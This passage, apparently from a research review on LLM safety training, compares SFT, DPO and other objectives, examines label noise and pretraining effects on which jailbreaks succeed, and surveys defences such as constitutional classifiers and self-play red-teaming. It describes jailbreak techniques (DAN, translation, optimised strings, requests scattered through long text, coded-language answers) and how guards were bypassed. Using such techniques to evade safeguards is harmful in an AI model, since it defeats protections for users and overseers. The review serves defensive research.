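Some of the SFT models looked safe until an optimised string was added to the prompt. One of them, trained on Llama 2 7B's answers to ordinary users' prompts, refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but the strings quickly jailbroke it. Llama 2 7B is itself robust, but training on its answers did not make this model robust.

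The two groups of models also differed in their data, and developers had put several of the preference-trained ones through extensive testing by people trying to break them. Meade and colleagues made one comparison with the same data, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF once with SFT and once with DPO. The strings worked about equally well on both. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work properly. HH-RLHF is also poor training data for either method, since few of its preferred answers to harmful requests are good refusals.

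### Six training objectives on harmless data

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, asked how much further training on harmless tasks weakens models that have already learned to refuse. They trained instruction-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and tested them with five simple jailbreaks, including DAN and translation into Zulu. They compared SFT and DPO with four other objectives:

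- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so the model learns to imitate the preferred answer as well as to rank it above the rejected one.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a drift penalty.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates that behaviour with being asked for it.

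When trained on up to 50,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was about equally vulnerable under every objective. Beyond that, the success rate of DAN attacks rose fastest with SFT and DPO and was lowest with ORPO. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model had a lower ASR than the model trained with inoculation prompting (8.7% compared with 9.3%), but it also solved fewer of the mathematics problems (60.0% compared with 73.5%).

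Averaged over all amounts of training, the differences between training objectives are much smaller than the paper's title suggests. For mathematics, ASR was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT, 9.1% with DPO and 11.5%, the highest, with the drift penalty, which the paper describes as protective. In the other three subjects, ASR was between 10.8% and 12.4% for every objective, with margins of error of nearly two points. These averages may hide larger differences after long training, but they show no consistent gap between SFT and DPO.

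The data also differed slightly between objectives, because DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers as the rejected ones and SFT did not use them. The paper's formula for DPO leaves out the reference model. If the experiments did the same, they tested a version of DPO without its usual limit on drift from that model.

### Why these studies disagree

The type of attack doesn't explain why preference training appeared to help in one study and hurt in another. Wang, He and colleagues also used GCG, the main attack in the trigger study, and the DPO stage gave no real protection against it. The attack's success rate went from 12.9% to 50.0% on MiniCPM-2B, from 67.1% to 65.7% on H2O-Danube and from 68.6% to 72.9% on H2O-Danube2.

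The preference data are a better explanation. The robust models in the trigger study were trained on preferences about safety. The small models' DPO stages probably focused on general helpfulness, and the preferred answers in the six-objective comparison solved harmless tasks. In the two experiments that used nearly the same data for SFT and DPO, the two methods performed about equally well.

The evidence so far suggests that the content of the preference data matters more than the choice between SFT and DPO. But neither of the two matched experiments is a strong test, because one used a very small model with poor safety data and the other used harmless tasks. None of these studies compared SFT and DPO by training an ordinary-sized model on a broad, well-checked set of safety data.

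### The same pairs in a different order

Changes to the DPO procedure can have a large effect even when the data stay the same. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose refusals other developers had disabled. They ranked preference pairs by difficulty, counting a pair as easy if the model's own answer resembled the safe answer more than the unsafe one. They trained in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and used the model from each stage as the reference model for the next.

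Averaged over the three models and five kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate was 37.4% after standard DPO and 20.9% after staged training. Over-refusal stayed close to zero. Each figure averages three training runs, and both methods used the same number of training steps, except that Yi had fewer in staged training. The source datasets contain few deliberately disguised prompts, so staged training made the models more resistant to jailbreaks without adding jailbreaks to the training data.

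Part of the gain from staged training came from the order of the training pairs alone. On plain harmful requests from three benchmarks, staged training reduced harmful answers by 13.6 points compared with standard DPO. Introducing harder pairs gradually, without changing the reference model, reduced them by 9.7 points. Replacing the reference model lets the trained model drift further from its starting point, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

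Poorly covered topics remained at a disadvantage even with better training. Kumar and colleagues looked separately at harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in these categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the better-covered ones. Both rates fell by about three-quarters, so harmful answers were still about 1.7 times as common in the rare categories, compared with 1.8 times before.

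### Errors in the labels

Estimates of label noise, the share of wrong labels, vary widely because researchers define it differently. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 39% for HH-RLHF and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. Yet Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, and *Negating Negatives* (2024), using a different classifier, found that 33.9% were harmful.

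A dataset can have a low noise rate and still contain many harmful preferred answers, because a correct ranking may only pick out the less harmful of two harmful answers. Kumar and colleagues also judged 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF to be safe. This is mostly because the label "rejected" often means less helpful rather than harmful. They removed pairs with harmful preferred answers or safe rejected answers before training, but trained all their models on the cleaned data, so their main comparison doesn't show how much the cleaning helped.

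Random labelling errors may do less damage than one would expect. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs and found that reward models remained fairly accurate, though less confident. Suppose people would prefer one answer 90% of the time, and 30% of the labels are then flipped at random. The expected share of labels favouring that answer falls to $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$, which is still a majority. The study didn't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

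Real labelling errors are systematic, and they seem to be more common on disguised requests. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, one of the sources of the Olmo 3 safety data. They changed the label from safe to harmful for 18.7% of jailbreak-like prompts but only 7.0% of plain ones. If a dataset consistently labels harmful requests with one kind of disguise as safe, more examples of them will make the model worse, even though a coverage audit would count that disguise as present.

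Changing the labelling method can also shift over-refusal. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) used a language model to record facts about each prompt and answer, such as whether the prompt asked for practical steps, and fixed rules to turn these facts into labels. They compared labels that used a single reading of each prompt for all its answers with labels that used a fresh reading with each answer. After DPO on the same 465 pairs, the single-reading labels led to a refusal rate three percentage points lower on harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. The experiment was small and didn't include jailbreaks.

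### Disagreement between raters

Some labels are uncertain because people disagree about what is harmful. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, including small differences such as "agree" against "strongly agree". On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity among raters in the same social group was only 0.33 to 0.44.

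Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) analysed a separate set of 107,620 comments and found that religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most significant effects on toxicity ratings.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on these ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than those trained on men's. How disagreement between raters was handled had a larger effect. The toxicity score fell by 0.242 when every rating was kept, 0.229 when ratings were averaged, 0.158 when the majority vote was used, and 0.039 when only unanimous ratings were kept. The unanimous set was probably much smaller, which may explain its poor result. Averaging and majority voting both give one label per answer, so the gap between them suggests that disagreement contains useful information, unless many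 answers had no majority and were dropped.

No study appears to have tested whether a wider pool of raters makes a model harder to jailbreak. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness, but a model can be polite and still give dangerous instructions. Such a test is hard to run on existing data because public preference datasets rarely include detailed information about their raters, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes. Researchers would need to collect equal numbers of ratings from a narrow pool and a wide pool, on the same answers to the same prompts, and then test the models trained on each set of ratings against attacks absent from training.

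## How much depends on the base model and later fine-tuning?

Two models trained on the same feedback data with the same method can still differ in which jailbreaks work on them. Some of this difference arises during pretraining. Fine-tuning a finished model for a new task can also weaken its refusals, even if the new data is harmless.

### 150 models with the same safety training

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of pretraining. The study used 75 one-billion-parameter base models from DataDecide, an Allen Institute for AI project that pretrained models on 25 datasets, three times on each, changing only the random seed that sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training text. Chang and colleagues put each base model through the same SFT and DPO twice, with the examples in a different order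 each time, which made 150 models. The SFT data contained 110,800 safety examples, about 90% of them from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

They sent every model 3,212 jailbreaks, 20 times each, and recorded the share of answers that a judge did not count as refusals. Of these prompts, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak's evaluation set. The other 1,212 were human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench, which combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates.

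To compare two models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates, prompt by prompt. This measures whether the same prompts work on both models, whatever their average rates. In an invented example with four prompts, three models all have an average rate of 50%:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 20% |
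| 3 | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 90% |

The correlation between A and B is 0.96, so an attacker who knows what works on A can do well against B. The correlation between A and C is −1, so the same attacker would choose the prompts that work worst on C. The average attack success rate would be the same for all three.

Rates based on 20 answers are noisy, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

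$$
r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}
$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the observed correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are their reliabilities, estimated by comparing two halves of each model's answers. For an observed correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of 0.945, which are typical values for two copies of one pretraining run, the corrected figure is 0.984. The averages across the study were:

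| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---:|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the pretraining data | 0.779 |

The order was the same for all 25 datasets. Repeating pretraining on the same data changed the pattern of weaknesses much more than reordering the feedback data did, and also changing the pretraining data made little difference. This headline result is about pretraining data and can't show how much feedback data matter, because all 150 models had the same feedback data.

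Even reusing the random seed didn't reproduce the pattern. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with its original seed, and the three models' patterns had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.844. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic are enough to make two runs with the same seed produce different models.

Much of the difference between runs seems to lie in the refusal signal. For each prompt, the researchers set a model's signal at one layer to the value from a model of another run, after matching the two models' average levels. Changing this one number per prompt closed about half the gap between the correlation for different runs and that for copies of one run.

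The pretraining data may matter more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. Pretraining data accounted for an estimated 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the feedback data. These shares are very uncertain (the 49% could be anywhere from 12% to 70%), and with a different judge the pretraining run had the largest share.

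### Replacing the safety data

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues also tested the effect of the feedback data. They repeated SFT on the three base models from one pretraining dataset, replacing all 110,800 safety examples with examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, the harmless part of HH-RLHF and two NVIDIA safety datasets. They kept the number of training examples with refusals of harmful prompts at 52,123 and did not change the other 755,338 SFT examples or the DPO stage.

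| Pair of models | All jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | HarmBench, human-written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same run, both with original safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Different runs, both with original safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Different runs, both with new safety data | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.772 |
| Same run, one with each set of safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different runs, one with each set of safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

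Chang and colleagues predicted that models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data would be more alike than models from different runs with the same safety data. Instead, changing the safety data reduced the correlation to 0.558, while changing the pretraining run reduced it only to 0.814. They therefore limit their main conclusion to models with the same safety training.

Almost all of the change was on the WildJailbreak prompts. The original safety data included 49,965 WildJailbreak training examples, and the new data had none. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, the correlation between models from the same run with different safety data was 0.821, slightly higher than between models from different runs with the same safety data.

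This is unusually direct evidence that coverage matters, because the base models, the number of safety examples and the number of refusals of harmful prompts were the same. If safety data taught only a general tendency to refuse, replacing that data might raise or lower the success rate of every jailbreak, but the same prompts should still succeed most often. Memorization of exact prompts is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers had already removed test prompts that overlapped closely with the original training data.

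The swap doesn't show that removing coverage makes a model weaker. Chang and colleagues expected the new safety data to leave the models more vulnerable, but the average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%. The new data may have covered other useful attacks, since NVIDIA has included common jailbreak techniques in its safety data. The models may also have begun to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak, because the swap removed WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes, which had kept over-refusal low in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. We can't tell whether this happened, because over-refusal rates weren't reported for the swap.

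The two sets of safety data also differed in ways unrelated to attacks. The original set contained 10,087 refusals of harmless prompts, and the new one contained none. About 4% of the pairs in the unchanged DPO stage reused prompts that the swap had removed from SFT, which may have weakened the swap's effect.

The experiment was also small. The split between WildJailbreak and HarmBench is based on three base models and one replacement set, and the researchers made it after seeing the overall result. They repeated the swap on six base models from two other pretraining datasets, where models from the same run had correlations of 0.553 and 0.578 across the two sets of safety data. But those base models came from closely related datasets, and the researchers used the same replacement safety data.

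The base model still had a detectable effect after the swap. Using all the jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues could match each of the 12 retrained models to its own pretraining run among the 75, but only by a narrow margin.

### What a single checkpoint can show

If researchers fine-tune one base model once on each of two feedback datasets, some of the difference between the resulting models will be due to chance. In the 150-model study, a model's average non-refusal rate varied with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points when the safety training was repeated with the examples in a new order. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 2.1$, or about 3 points, so two equally good feedback datasets could appear to differ by as much as six points.

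Comparing checkpoints built on different base models is even less reliable. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets using one model from each, they ranked the datasets incorrectly 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per dataset. Using a single model's rate to estimate the rate for its dataset gave a standard error of 3.4 points, and averaging over three base models reduced it to 2.0.

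By this standard, the largest effects of coverage are unlikely to be due to chance. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* cut the attack success rate by more than 54 points by replacing 2,000 plain examples with 2,000 mixed ones. Wu and colleagues found that using six attack methods instead of one gave an advantage of five or six points on outside collections of jailbreaks, but this difference could be due to chance if each figure came from a single training run. Larger models may vary less than these one-billion-parameter ones.

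The benefit of a feedback dataset can also depend on the base model. The new safety data reduced the non-refusal rate by about 24 points with the first pretraining dataset, but only 16 and 14 points with the other two. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues likewise found that Llama and Qwen models responded differently to more Egida data. A researcher who tested only one of these base models could correctly find that the data helps but badly misjudge how much.

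Rankings of attacks are even less stable. The same one of the 91 HarmBench templates was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on the second model 2.2% of the time if the two shared a run and 25.3% of the time if they did not. A finding that a dataset leaves a model weakest against a particular attack may therefore hold only for the checkpoint tested.

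Errors by the judge add to the uncertainty. Two of the researchers labelled 400 answers from the 150 models without seeing the judge's labels. In the main comparison, the judge counted 55% of answers as non-refusals, while the researchers counted 30%. The judge found nearly all the real non-refusals, but little more than half of the answers it flagged were real non-refusals. Correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate across the study from 52.8% to 27.8%.

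The correction barely affected the correlations. In a separate check, the same two people labelled 1,200 answers from four models, and their labels also showed that models from the same run were more alike than models from different runs. Comparisons of average rates are more vulnerable to the judge's errors, because different feedback data can change the style of a model's answers and therefore how often the judge is wrong. After the swap, about 76% of the judge's non-refusal labels were correct. Applying the two corrections would change the fall from 49% to 25% into a fall from about 26% to 19%. This is only a rough estimate, because the audit included very few answers from the original versions of these models. Chang and colleagues did not correct the rates in the swap.

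### Losing safeguards to harmless training

Later fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that initially refused almost every request in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. Fine-tuning them on just 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so the models had not simply broken down.

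The fine-tuned models seem to have kept much of what they had learned about refusing. Guo and colleagues decoded the activations at each layer to see which words they made likely at the start of the answer. On harmful prompts, refusal words still became more likely through the later layers, but after fine-tuning, compliance words became even more likely. Transferring activations between the models from before and after fine-tuning showed that the last layers largely determined whether the answer began with refusal or compliance.

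A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal. A fixed refusal-style opening reduced the attack success rate by 50% without further training. Both results suggest that the harmless examples had overridden the earlier safety training without erasing it. The experiment measured refusal on only one benchmark, so it can't show whether protection against every kind of disguise returns equally quickly.

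Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, found far less damage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets and attacked it with three methods that optimise strings:

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Mean ASR |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 18.8% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 52,002 | 20.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% |
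| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers, first set | 4,948 | 42.5% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers, second set | 4,994 | 61.7% |

The test appears to have used 80 requests, so the largest increase from harmless data, 2.9 percentage points, is about seven more successful attacks out of 240. That difference is too small to show that legal or cybersecurity data are riskier than general instructions.

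The training method probably explains some of the gap between the two studies. Pandey and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they stopped training once the loss reached a fixed level. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early damage, although the protection weakened with more data. Similarly, when Vennemeyer and colleagues trained on mathematics, larger differences in attack success appeared only after long training.

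### Which harmless examples do the damage?

Researchers disagree about whether some harmless examples weaken safety much more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that selected harmless examples the model represents similarly to harmful ones, and found that training on them weakened safety. According to the survey in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), other researchers have looked for outliers, or for examples whose training updates conflict with those from safety data.

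The damage to safety may come from the format of the examples rather than their resemblance to harmful data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) noted in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that the Alpaca examples selected for resembling harmful data were mostly requests for lists. They also grouped Alpaca by the model's internal activity and trained on 100 examples drawn at random from a group of list requests. This did more damage than training on the examples selected for resembling harmful data, even though choosing the 100 examples required no harmful data. Examples that closely resemble one another may all push the model in the same direction.

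Guo and colleagues found no such difference. They compared examples whose updates conflicted most with safety training, examples whose updates conflicted least, and a random sample, and all three did similar damage. Their models may have been too fragile for the choice to matter, because if any 100 examples can remove most of a model's refusals, a more harmful selection can't do much further damage.

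Comparing whole datasets, Pandey and colleagues found that higher attack success correlated most strongly with toxic prompts and answers, long answers, and a narrow vocabulary in the answers. But the two harmful datasets had all of these features and by far the highest attack success, so this analysis of only six datasets mostly separates harmful data from harmless data. Among the harmless datasets, toxicity predicted attack success poorly. The legal dataset's prompts were less toxic than Alpaca's, but fine-tuning on it led to slightly higher attack success.

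### Similarity between safety data and later tasks

Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether the choice of safety data can help refusals survive later fine-tuning. They suspected that a model would lose refusals more easily if it had learned them from examples similar to the later task. They trained Llama 2 7B, a base model, on general conversations and on safe answers to questions from BeaverTails. For each later task, they ranked the safety examples by how similar the model's internal activity was on the example and on the task. They then trained versions on the 5,000 most similar examples, the 5,000 least similar, a random 5,000, and all 7,774.

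The later tasks were the Alpaca instructions, SAMSum (summaries of chat conversations), the 100 list requests, and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Before this further training, the versions with 5,000 safety examples had harmfulness scores of about 7%. Afterwards the scores were:

| Later task | All safety data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca | 32.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
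| SAMSum | 29.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| List requests | 69.7% | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| Harmful examples | 64.0% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

The least similar safety data did better than the most similar by three to five points on the first three tasks, but worse on the harmful examples. The scores are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, which would give a margin of error of about eight points for a difference between independent samples. The gaps on the three tasks all favor the least similar data, which is some evidence for the effect, but each gap is small. When the researchers repeated the Alpaca test with 1,000 safety examples, the random selection did worst, at 56.3%, compared with 48.3% for the most similar.

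The paper's headline reduction of 10.33 points comes from a version in which safety examples also made up 3% of the Alpaca data. The harmfulness score in that version was 27.7% with the most similar safety data and 17.3% with the least similar. Hsiung and colleagues conclude that companies offering fine-tuning should measure similarity and choose a starting model whose safety data differ from the customer's task.

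Leaving out the similar examples is a poor way to achieve this. On every task, training on all the safety data gave a lower score than training on any selection of 5,000 examples, even though the full set included the most similar ones. Hsiung and colleagues recommend keeping safety data secret, because an attacker could use public data to choose the most damaging examples for later fine-tuning. But secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking what the data cover.

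### Keeping safety examples in the mix

Developers can reduce the damage by including safety examples in later fine-tuning. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether it matters which ones they choose. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples, then tested it on harmful requests strengthened with attacks. The attack success rates were:

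| Safety examples added | Random choice | Even across harm topics | Even across topics, refusals only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Covering the harm topics evenly helped most at 150 examples, where it lowered attack success by four points, and using only refusals lowered it by another three. With 1,000 examples, all three methods were within a point of one another. Increasing the number of randomly chosen examples from 50 to 1,000 had a much larger effect, lowering attack success by nearly 44 points. Pham and colleagues also found that adding too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

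The experiment balanced harm topics but not attack tactics, so it tests only one kind of coverage. If it started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, the safety examples were also teaching the model to refuse for the first time. A model with extensive earlier safety training might need fewer of these examples, as the quick recovery in Guo and colleagues' experiments suggests.

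## Can gaps be closed by adding examples or generating attacks during training?

Adding examples can close a known gap, as the past-tense repair showed, but someone has to find the gap first. Researchers have tried to anticipate new attacks by expanding a few observed attacks into many, by training an attacker and a defence against each other, and by perturbing a model's internal activations instead of writing prompts. Each approach has improved resistance to some attacks absent from training, but determined attackers still succeed.

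### Expanding a few observed attacks

Peng and colleagues used one example of each of six attack strategies to train a guard model that cut attack success more than 240-fold on those strategies and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. They gave each example to Llama-3.1-70B, which summarised the strategy and then imitated it for a different harmful request, and they repeated this to get 1,000 new attacks per strategy. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these attacks and ordinary user prompts, and tested it with three chat models.

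The experiment also separates variety from the amount of training, which the Egida experiments did not. When Peng and colleagues generated fewer imitations, they repeated the examples they had until the dataset was the same size. Averaged over the original strategies and the variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the dataset held only copies of the original examples and about 1.3% when it held the full set of imitations. Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped less reliably than generating more of them.

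Refusals of ordinary prompts barely rose, partly because the guard had been trained on prompts from the same source, WildChat. The approach's main weakness is that a developer must notice an attack before responding to it. Peng and colleagues therefore think the approach is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer could do great harm.

### From written rules to training data

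In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic generated examples before attacks appeared. They first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote prompts and answers for each category.

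To widen coverage, the researchers translated and paraphrased this material and applied known jailbreak techniques to it, alone and in combination. They also had a model generate new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. The rules determine which topics the data covers, and the transformations determine which tactics it covers. The researchers trained two guards on this data. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the chat model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway.

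To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody submitted an attack that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused many more harmless prompts than later versions did.

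A later version of the guards, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed for each answer by 23.7%. In an automated test, the system refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreaks with these guards, compared with 14% without them. The evidence of low overhead comes from a different version than the evidence from thousands of hours of human attacks.

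### When the guard can't see enough

More training examples can't fully make up for information that a guard never receives. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text. Attackers could also get the model to answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the guard that checked answers did not receive.

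The researchers replaced the two guards with one that reads the prompt and the answer together. They reused the kind of guard that had previously read only prompts, with no special training for the new task. Paid testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design, and they found two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate roughly halved, but the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

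Checking everything with one large guard took about 50% more compute than the old design, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first check. A linear probe, a simple classifier that runs on activations the chat model already computes, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. This system used less than 1/40 of the single guard's compute and flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight test questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would.

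An earlier two-stage version, without probes, had also survived its bounty programme in this sense, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and much effort. Both papers tested only questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A written rule may be harder to apply to fraud or harassment, where the same text can be harmful or harmless depending on who uses it.

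### An attacker that learns from the guard

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trained a guard model, but kept generating new attacks as the guard improved. The attacker draws on a pool of strategies that grew from 50 to 200 during training. It collects strategies from public sources, combines and alters existing ones, and revises those that fail. A new strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from the others and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a test model.

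In each of 20 rounds, the attacker disguised training prompts, making up to 20 attempts at each until the guard misclassified it. The guard then trained on the disguised prompts with the correct labels. For the test, Qi and colleagues kept several attack families out of the whole process, separating families by mechanism and not by wording. They combined 30 strategies from those families with 100 harmful requests and recorded how often each guard marked the resulting prompts as safe:

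| Guard | ASR, held-out families |
|---|---:|
| DARWIN, when the pool had 50 strategies | 54% |
| Trained throughout on a fixed pool of 50 | 49% |
| Growing pool, but no feedback from the guard | 38% |
| DARWIN, when the pool had 200 strategies | 26% |

Training on the same 50 strategies throughout left the guard almost as vulnerable as it was early in training. This is some of the best evidence that generating new attacks improves resistance to other kinds of attack. The starting guard, Qwen3Guard, may already have seen some of the "held-out" families in its earlier training, but that applies equally to every row of the table. The paper lists only one random seed, so the 12-point benefit of feedback is less certain than the 28-point fall. The test prompts were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could adapt them to the finished guard would probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

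The gains were smaller on nine public benchmarks. A guard trained on a fixed dataset made with all 200 strategies caught 89.6% of harmful prompts on average. When new attacks were written against the current guard during training, the average was 90.3% with only 100 strategies and 92.5% with all 200. Letting the pool of strategies evolve during training raised it to 95.0%. All these guards had the same number of training examples, so the rise from 90.3% to 92.5% measures the benefit of more strategies fairly directly.

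Harmful prompts made up only a tenth of the training data. Each round's 500 examples included 25 disguised harmful prompts and 225 disguised harmless ones, and the other 250 were undisguised in the same proportions. The guard needed the harmless prompts to avoid blocking too many harmless requests. The full guard passed 80.0% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, but this fell to 59.0% when Qi and colleagues stopped disguising the harmless training prompts and to 25.0% when they removed harmless prompts altogether. Both changes made the guard catch more harmful prompts, so a developer who measured only detection would have chosen the guard that passed the fewest harmless requests.

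Training against one attacker doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Qi and colleagues tested DARWIN's attacker on four chat models from two earlier projects, MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment, each of which had trained a model against its own evolving attacker. With up to 60 queries per request, DARWIN's attacker succeeded 92% to 100% of the time. Testing DARWIN's guard against an attacker developed by someone else would be equally informative.

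### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained the chat model itself. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the same model rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A judge model scores the exchange. The attacker is rewarded if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender is rewarded for avoiding both. In each role, the model first writes out reasoning that the other role cannot see.

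Liu and colleagues proved a safety guarantee for a simplified version of this game in which a refusal always scores zero and harmful answers score below zero. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender responds to every prompt in a way the judge rates as safe. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt, which would contradict the equilibrium. But real training may never reach such an equilibrium, and a model that refused everything would also satisfy the guarantee.

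Self-play against a changing defender kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6 instead of 1.9. The attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on the meaning of the prompts.

The defenders trained by self-play were also more robust than those trained on a fixed set of attacks. For Qwen2.5-14B, the results in per cent were:

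| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak test | ASR, DAN | ASR, HarmBench jailbreaks | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 95.6 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 96.8 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 97.1 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 94.7 |
| Fixed attacks plus general SFT | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 96.9 |
| Self-play plus general SFT | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.3 |

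Self-play alone made the model worse at conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4o on a test of general instructions fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding SFT on ordinary prompts raised the win rate to 38.1% but reduced the safety gain, and the advantage over fixed attacks disappeared on DAN.

The version without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks, yet its defender was about as robust as the one trained with reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that varied attacks explain the improvement. The defender may benefit mainly from facing attacks aimed at its current weaknesses, even if those attacks resemble one another. Variety may matter more for reducing over-refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the version without reasoning answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, compared with 93.6% for the full method, although the full method's reasoning and general SFT could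 also explain the difference.

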